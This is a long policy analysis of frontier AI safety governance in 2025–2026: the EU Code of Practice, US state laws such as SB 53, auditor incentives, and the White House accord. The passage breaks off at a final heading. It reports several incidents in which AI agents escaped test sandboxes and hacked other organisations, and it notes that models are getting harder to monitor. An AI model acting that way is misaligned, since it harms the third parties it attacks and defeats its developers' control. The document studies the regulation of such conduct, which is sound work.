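*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments covering a model from planning to use. A company first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer,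 with placeholders for the decisions a real company would have to make.

The company then identifies the risks the model poses. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

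To analyse a risk, the company gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a percentage and a sum in euros, or just a word such as "moderate". The company continues monitoring after release. It must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similar to one already judged safe.

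The company also decides which risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The company can proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin, which must allow for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

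The code's requirements for safeguards against misuse are open-ended. The safeguards must be "appropriate" and withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. The code lists examples, such as filtering the training data and vetting users, but makes none of them compulsory. The security requirements are much more specific. A company must at least protect an unreleased model against insiders and against a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and 256-bit encryption, which a company can replace with others that achieve the same objective. These requirements are probably more precise because computer security experts have had decades to agree on good practice.

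By the time it releases a model, the company must normally give the AI Office a Model Report justifying the release. It must also assign responsibility for risk to named levels of its organisation and keep records. After a serious incident, it must send an initial report by the same deadlines as in the draft of EN 18286, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

### What a provider must show about its tests

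The code requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". An appendix explains what this involves, and the Model Report must contain enough information for the AI Office to check whether the evaluations meet this standard. The table lists the main requirements alongside the objections the AI Office could raise.

| Requirement | What the provider must produce | What the AI Office could contest |
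|---|---|---|
| Valid, reproducible tests | All relevant results, with the tasks, the scoring and any comparison with people | Small samples, leaked questions or tasks unlike real use |
| Full use of the model's abilities | A description of how the testers drew them out, for example with tools or fine-tuning | Whether an attacker could get more out of the model |
| Evidence of what the model did | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Whether the scores fit the samples |
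| Enough time and expertise | A description of the testers' access and resources | Much less than the 20 business days that the code considers appropriate for most tests |
| Independent outside testing | Any available report from the evaluator, or a justification for having none | The evaluator's independence, or how hard the company looked for one |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider sets a tier at solving half of a set of tasks related to biological weapons. The model succeeds in 20% of single attempts at each task, so the provider reports that it is well below the tier. With five independent attempts at each task, the model would succeed at least once on

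1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

of the tasks, which is above the tier. The AI Office could object that the code requires testers to match the methods of a likely attacker, who can also try five times. The provider could reply that a novice would not know which of the five answers was right. Both arguments are reasonable, and the code does not specify a number of attempts.

Other companies' practice might help settle such a dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reported methods with this part of the code, and its examples include results based on five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If most leading developers reported such results, a company that reported only single attempts would find that harder to defend.

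Five samples can easily miss a problem with a test. If a software fault had spoiled 10% of the attempts, five random samples would include a spoiled attempt only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5), compared with over 99% for 50 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first has to suspect that something is wrong.

### How the wording is meant to last

The code stays current largely through the phrase "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of these models currently accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. When somebody develops a better test, the requirement becomes stricter without an amendment, and a company may have to update the Model Report for a model it has already released.

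The drawback is that a company cannot find out from the code which test to run this year. It has to follow the research, make its own judgment, and be able to justify that judgment to the AI Office. If the two disagree, an EU court may have to decide. A Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is supposed to keep the interpretation consistent, so much of the code's practical meaning could emerge from discussions between the regulator and the companies it regulates. The definition of the state of the art offers some protection against a lax interpretation. It goes beyond best practice, so companies can't lower the requirement just by all accepting the same weak test.

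The Code also avoids fixing a level of safety by letting developers compare a new model with an older one. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than this reference model, its developer can skip independent outside evaluation and some of the reporting. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A company therefore doesn't have to repeat expensive trials for a small model that is plainly weaker than one already in use.

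However, a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference without having been assessed under the code, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. AILuminate's "Good" grade becomes harder to get as the reference systems improve, whereas under the code an old model can remain the reference for years. If the model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped.

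The code also lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk. If each of ten successive models scored one percentage point higher than the one before and then became the reference for the next, the last would score nine points higher than the first, although no single comparison would have shown a material change. Newer reference models must have gone through a full risk assessment, which should catch some of these gradual increases, but the code does not limit the cumulative increase. The developer decides which increases count as minor, though the AI Office can challenge that decision.

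The rules on tiers last for a different reason. The code lets each company define its own tiers and replace them as it learns more, so the code does not need a new version when a tier turns out to be badly drawn. As with the companies' earlier frameworks, two developers can give "acceptable" different meanings. The AI Office can argue that a tier is not appropriate or that its justification is weak, but the code contains no number to compare the tier with. The main gain over a purely voluntary framework is that a regulator can see changes. A signatory that drops a threshold, as Anthropic did in February 2026, must explain why in a change log and send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days.

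To keep its documents up to date, a company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months and update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions if, for example, nothing has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. It must also update earlier after certain events, such as a serious incident or a major improvement in testing methods. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every seven months, as METR estimates, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in six months and 3.3 in 12.

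These intervals are quite precise, since anyone can check a date. The triggers for an earlier update are vaguer, because the company must judge whether its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". A scheduled review also has limited effect if the company repeats the same weak test every six months.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

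The European Commission can now test a model itself instead of relying on the provider's report. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it require access to the source code and the weights (the model's learned parameters) and make the provider switch off logs that would record the testers' actions. Switching off the logs would protect secret test questions better than MLCommons' request that developers not record them. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, taking into account whether they have had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

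So far, the Commission has mainly asked for information. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that by late August it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most attention because their agents escaped test environments and hacked into other organisations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin's (2026) *AI must remain under human direction* cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said such requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how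 models are used.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

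Her last point exposes a weakness in the reporting deadlines. A company has five days to report a cybersecurity breach after it becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report a breach months after it happened and still meet the deadline. The AI Office would have to show that the monitoring was inadequate, and the code requires only that it be "appropriate".

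The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

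### Whether the rules reach models in testing

The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and development and the incidents happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, have argued that current rules do not cover the testing phase. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman told AFP that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official with a slightly narrower position, that the rules apply only when a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

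The code helps the Commission here, at least against signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic committed to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to isolating models so that they cannot escape. They would find it awkward to argue that such work lies outside the rules they signed up to. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so a court could find that a company broke its commitments but not the law. The argument does not work against Meta, which did not sign.

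The AI Office needs staff to use its legal powers, even where those powers are clear. It had around 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express. Agence Europe had earlier counted 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The New Indian Express also reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and compute figures. Without it, the AI Office can challenge gaps in a Model Report but may not notice that a test was poor if the report is complete and well written.

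### No request for a formal standard yet

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have asked CEN and CENELEC for a harmonised standard on general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was delaying the work so it could test the code first. Companies that want to follow a standard in the meantime may be able to rely on international ones where these cover the same topics as the code.

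Drafters have a good reason to wait before writing a standard. If they copied phrases such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" into a cited standard, the AI Office would have to disprove each company's interpretation. After a few years of decisions under the code, drafters could see which terms need a precise definition and which tests are stable enough to specify. The drawback is that companies have to learn what the code means one enforcement case at a time, and no case has yet produced a decision.

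The delay could also last much longer than the Commission intends. If it requested a standard in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in June 2030.

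## Laws that leave the safety standard to the developer

US state laws leave more of the safety standard to the developer than the EU Code of Practice does. California's SB 53, the first such law, requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, but contains no tests or pass marks of its own. The developer therefore writes most of the standard the state will hold it to. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and California is now considering whether the state should set the baseline instead.

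### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model above the 10^26 compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

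AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the full text of the law, lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law concentrates on catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than $1 billion in property damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The law specifies the size of the harm but not how likely it must be before a company has to hold a model back.

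One of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could commit to keeping an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or it could say that it reviews relevant standards and uses the ones it finds helpful. Both describe an approach, which is all the law requires. Developers can add new standards to their frameworks without an amendment to the law, but they are not required to.

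The reporting duties are more definite. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

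A company can change its framework at any time without a regulator's approval. The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In principle, it could relax a limit, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification four weeks later.

### The evidence dilemma

The best argument for this design is in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November. The report describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who respond too early to a technology that changes this fast may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later laws. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies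 check the companies' claims. The title comes from the ethos of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded the law.

Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. Their argument seems to favour a lot of detail. To learn which practices work, someone must be able to tell later whether the company kept its promises and whether they helped, and a promise such as "We test rigorously" is too vague for that. Writing the detail into the statute would bring back the risk of entrenching bad rules. Detail therefore fits best in the company's own framework, which is easy to revise, but it is hard to get the company to include it.

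So far the law has probably missed some of the evidence it was written to collect. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If nobody was injured, a company could therefore plausibly argue that it did not have to report an agent's escape from a test environment, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also describes the bar for reporting as high. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

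The public will learn less than the state does, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027.

The law also provides little of the verification that its defenders emphasise. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to hire any. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft that would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young audit industry time to grow. The final law omitted the audit requirement.

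### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, so all three mainly apply to the same few companies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
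| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State body that receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Compulsory independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York dates and deadline. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines, including 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, a company that has to tell New York and Illinois about an incident within three days will have little reason to wait 15 days to tell California, at least when the incident counts as serious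 in all three states.

Fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, whereas the EU's maximum is at least €15 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) also puts New York's maximum at $1 million for a first violation. Illinois sets a separate limit for subsequent violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

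When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law, she complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments made in response aligned it with California's law, which leaves most of the specifics to the companies. But they also gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which it might use to add detail without another amendment.

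The states are more willing to use outside documents for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. If a company chooses to follow that document, breaching it also breaches SB 53. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a similar power in New York. SB 53 has no such arrangement for the developer's safety framework.

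Illinois goes furthest on verification, requiring each large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules on what auditors can see and what the company must publish (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audits are meant to find out whether developers "are actually adhering to their stated protocols", as the law firm Akerman puts it, which is a narrower question than whether the protocols are good.

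### What an auditor could conclude

How much an auditor can find depends on what the developer wrote. In a hypothetical example, one developer's framework contains this sentence: *Before a major release, we test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and apply safeguards appropriate to the results.*

A competitor's framework is more precise: *Before every release, an outside team spends at least 20 working days trying to get the model to break into ten test networks. If it breaks into more than two, we do not release it until a new test brings the number down to two or fewer.*

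The table shows what an auditor could conclude about the same conduct under each sentence.

| What the developer did before release | Vague sentence | Precise sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Breach, unless the release was not "major" | Breach |
| Tested for 12 days, two networks broken into | No clear breach | Breach, eight days short |
| Tested for 20 days, five networks broken into, added a filter | No breach if a filter is "appropriate" | Breach |
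| Tested for 20 days, one network broken into | Compliance | Compliance |

The auditor can be confident that a developer breached the vague sentence only if the developer did almost nothing. Suppose the developer with the precise sentence cuts its test to 12 days to meet a launch date, and its model breaks into two networks. The audit report records a failure. Its competitor, with the vague sentence, tests for three days, sees its model break into five networks, and adds a filter. The competitor may well get a clean report, although its model looks more dangerous and the company knows less about it.

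Precise wording doesn't guarantee a strict limit either. If the developer had written "more than nine" instead of "more than two", the auditor could check compliance just as easily, but the check would be worth very little.

### Why the audit can reward vagueness

Even a conscientious company will sometimes miss a precise target. Suppose its framework contains k precise promises, and each has a chance p of an accidental breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

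1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a company makes 40 promises and has a 3% chance of breaching each one in a given year, it has a 70% chance of breaching at least one that year. Rewriting 30 of them in terms too vague to breach would cut that chance to 26% without making its models any safer. Anthropic, for example, loosened its framework after lapses such as a late round of tests. Under SB 53, missing a deadline like that could be a violation.

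Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably cost a developer more than the fines, so they are probably the stronger incentive. The company in the example would expect 1.2 breaches a year, or at most $1.2 million in fines, which a large developer could easily pay. A written finding that a developer broke its own safety rules would make both bad publicity and lawsuits more likely.

Publishing the frameworks can also push companies to make their promises more precise. Researchers and competitors can compare the frameworks, and a company with noticeably vaguer promises may be embarrassed into improving them. This should have some effect on companies that sell themselves as careful. But few customers will read the frameworks, and companies may redact parts of them to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading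 statements about compliance, but a claim to have kept a vague promise is hard to prove false, so the rule gives companies another reason to be vague.

Liability, too, gives companies reasons both to make precise commitments and to avoid them. A jury could treat an empty framework as a sign that the company did not take reasonable care. It could also treat failure to keep a precise promise as strong evidence of negligence, which will probably worry a company's lawyers more. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The case may indicate how much weight a court gives a company's own safety documents.

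Requiring minimum content seems a more promising remedy. SB 53 already lists the subjects that a framework must cover, and a stricter law could require developers to specify, for each capability threshold, a test, the result that triggers action, and the action. The legislature would not have to choose the numbers, so the requirement could last through many generations of models. The EU Code does part of this by requiring measurable risk tiers. A stricter law would deal with vague promises, but a company could still set its limit at "nine networks out of ten". To challenge that limit, someone outside the company would have to be able to judge whether it is adequate.

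### California's verification laws

Better auditors could supply that judgment if the law let them look beyond the company's own text. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that begin to create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state must consider their technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess, and must revise the criteria as technology and standards change. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

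SB 813 gives the state until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. Newsom moved that deadline up to 1 May 2027 in an executive order on 18 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. The criteria should therefore appear eight months before the Illinois audits begin.

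Companies can choose whether to use a designated organisation, and those that do gain only a limited legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, would have created a rebuttable presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. That resembles the EU's presumption of conformity and would have given companies a much stronger reason to seek certification. It would also have made lenient certifiers very attractive to them, so the legislature was probably right to drop the presumption while nobody had agreed on what a certifier should test.

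Even if designation shows that an auditor is competent, the auditor still needs something to compare the company's framework with. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of the company's decision-making. An audit of the model provides the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest. An audit of decision-making stays valid longest and needs the least specialist knowledge.

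Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three of them. An auditor who wants a report to stay accurate for a year has good reason to focus on who approved what. That information is useful, but an ISO/IEC 42001 audit already provides something close to it.

### Who pays the evaluators

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also want each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff.

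Evaluators may have a conflict of interest, because a company that dislikes their report can hire someone else next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". At a state senate hearing, a METR staff member spoke of "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

SB 813 allows an evaluator to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This stops companies from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator could still be lenient to win repeat business. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments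 should pay into a common fund, which Anthropic has also endorsed. The Federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

A common fund would end direct payments from developers to evaluators, but evaluators depend on developers for more than fees. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. A fund could have paid for the model access, but METR would still have needed OpenAI's consent or a legal right to see the company's records.

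Compulsory audits would provide that right, but they have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. His warning is fair for audits against rules the developer wrote itself, where the minimum can be very low, but it matters less if an outside body sets the minimum.

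### California's proposals of November 2026

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents a California state report whose first recommendation is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI. *The path for federal frontier AI governance* (Americans for Responsible Innovation) similarly demands that any federal law not leave developers to set the safety standards alone.

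According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess models throughout development and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or expertise. Other recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and allow the state to limit the use of AI to design AI. Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime.

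The division of labour resembles the one Roberts and Ziosi proposed for ISO, in which a stable text sits at the top and faster organisations supply the tests. It would solve the main problem with self-written frameworks, because an auditor could fail a company whose limit was too lax. But much would depend on who picked the auditor. Suppose the state standard forbids "serious help" with a cyberattack. One organisation might turn this into a limit of two networks out of ten, and another into a limit of five. If the developer could choose between them, it would in effect still be setting its own limit.

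According to CalMatters, the report suggests that California consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. Supporters usually defend this as a protection against biased reports. It would also stop companies from shopping for the easiest test, which may matter more while test methods vary so much. The state would still need to compare the tests, or a company's result would depend on which auditor it was assigned.

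None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement, as CalMatters quotes it, does not mention baseline standards, which will be much harder to write than a 48-hour deadline.

### Australia's plan for standards that change

Australia intends to legally require frontier AI companies to keep up with new standards. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory protections that would apply to every frontier AI company operating in the country, and released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent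 evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change".

A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical advice from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Companies would still write frameworks, as in California, but an outside text could override them. If the institute found that a test no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones, the government could replace the test without asking parliament to amend the law. This would address the problem that precise requirements soon become outdated more directly than the three US state laws do.

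The announcement included no draft law or start date. Piper Alderman notes that the government has yet to define a frontier AI company, a serious risk or "rapidly". It will also have to decide what "respond to" means. If a new cyberattack test came out in March, a company with a model released in January might have to run the test within weeks and withdraw the model if it failed. Or it might only have to explain, in the next edition of its framework, why it still preferred the old test.

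## The White House accord and the planned industry standards body

California and Australia have proposed to set safety standards by law, but the US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Three of the six, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning their own standards body. The accord was quick to write partly because it does not specify what auditors have to test. The planned body might eventually specify this.

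### Early access for the government

The federal approach began with an executive order on 1 June 2026, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which asked developers to let the government examine frontier models before wider release. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the next day (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier draft of the order had a much longer review period, and by July officials were negotiating benchmarks and timelines with the companies.

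SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the government expected access to models at least 30 days before release. Access would be voluntary, and the arrangement would reportedly cover only models with the most advanced hacking abilities. However, companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June had shown that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight.

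Officials met the largest developers on 4 August to settle the details, but they did not publish the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). It makes sense to keep test questions secret, but when the rules are secret too, it is hard for companies that weren't at the meeting to prepare, and outside researchers can't judge whether the tests are any good.

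### How the agent incidents led to the accord

By the time of the August meeting, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. A few days later, Anthropic reported that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and attacked other systems. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed that a model reached beyond its environment during a test, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

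Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings irresponsible, and Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes".

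Trump signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's call. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Those incidents clearly influenced the text, which commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They were probably not the only reason for the accord. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) presents the meeting as an attempt to calm public fears about AI, at a time when many communities were also fighting new data centres.

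The accord was drafted very quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he also drafted it. The drawback of this speed was that one of the companies making the promises reportedly wrote them.

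The other signatories were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Four layers of controls and audits

The accord's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits. The table lists the layers with the main points the accord leaves open.

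| Layer | What the company promises | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as intended) during training and deployment, and to prevent hacking | Which results are acceptable |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How independent the team is |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | What to test, who qualifies and who sees the report |
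| Committee of the board | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | What the directors must do about a serious finding |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The accord states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

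The board committee could be a real improvement. Basu notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the people who run the controls report to independent directors, which would make it harder for executives to suppress such a warning, though the directors might still decide to do very little.

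According to NEPM, companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU Code of Practice, which already commits them to outside testing of their riskiest models in most cases. The accord probably adds more for Meta, which has not signed the code.

Outside experts were divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours light regulation, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NEPM that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

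### What an auditor would have to test
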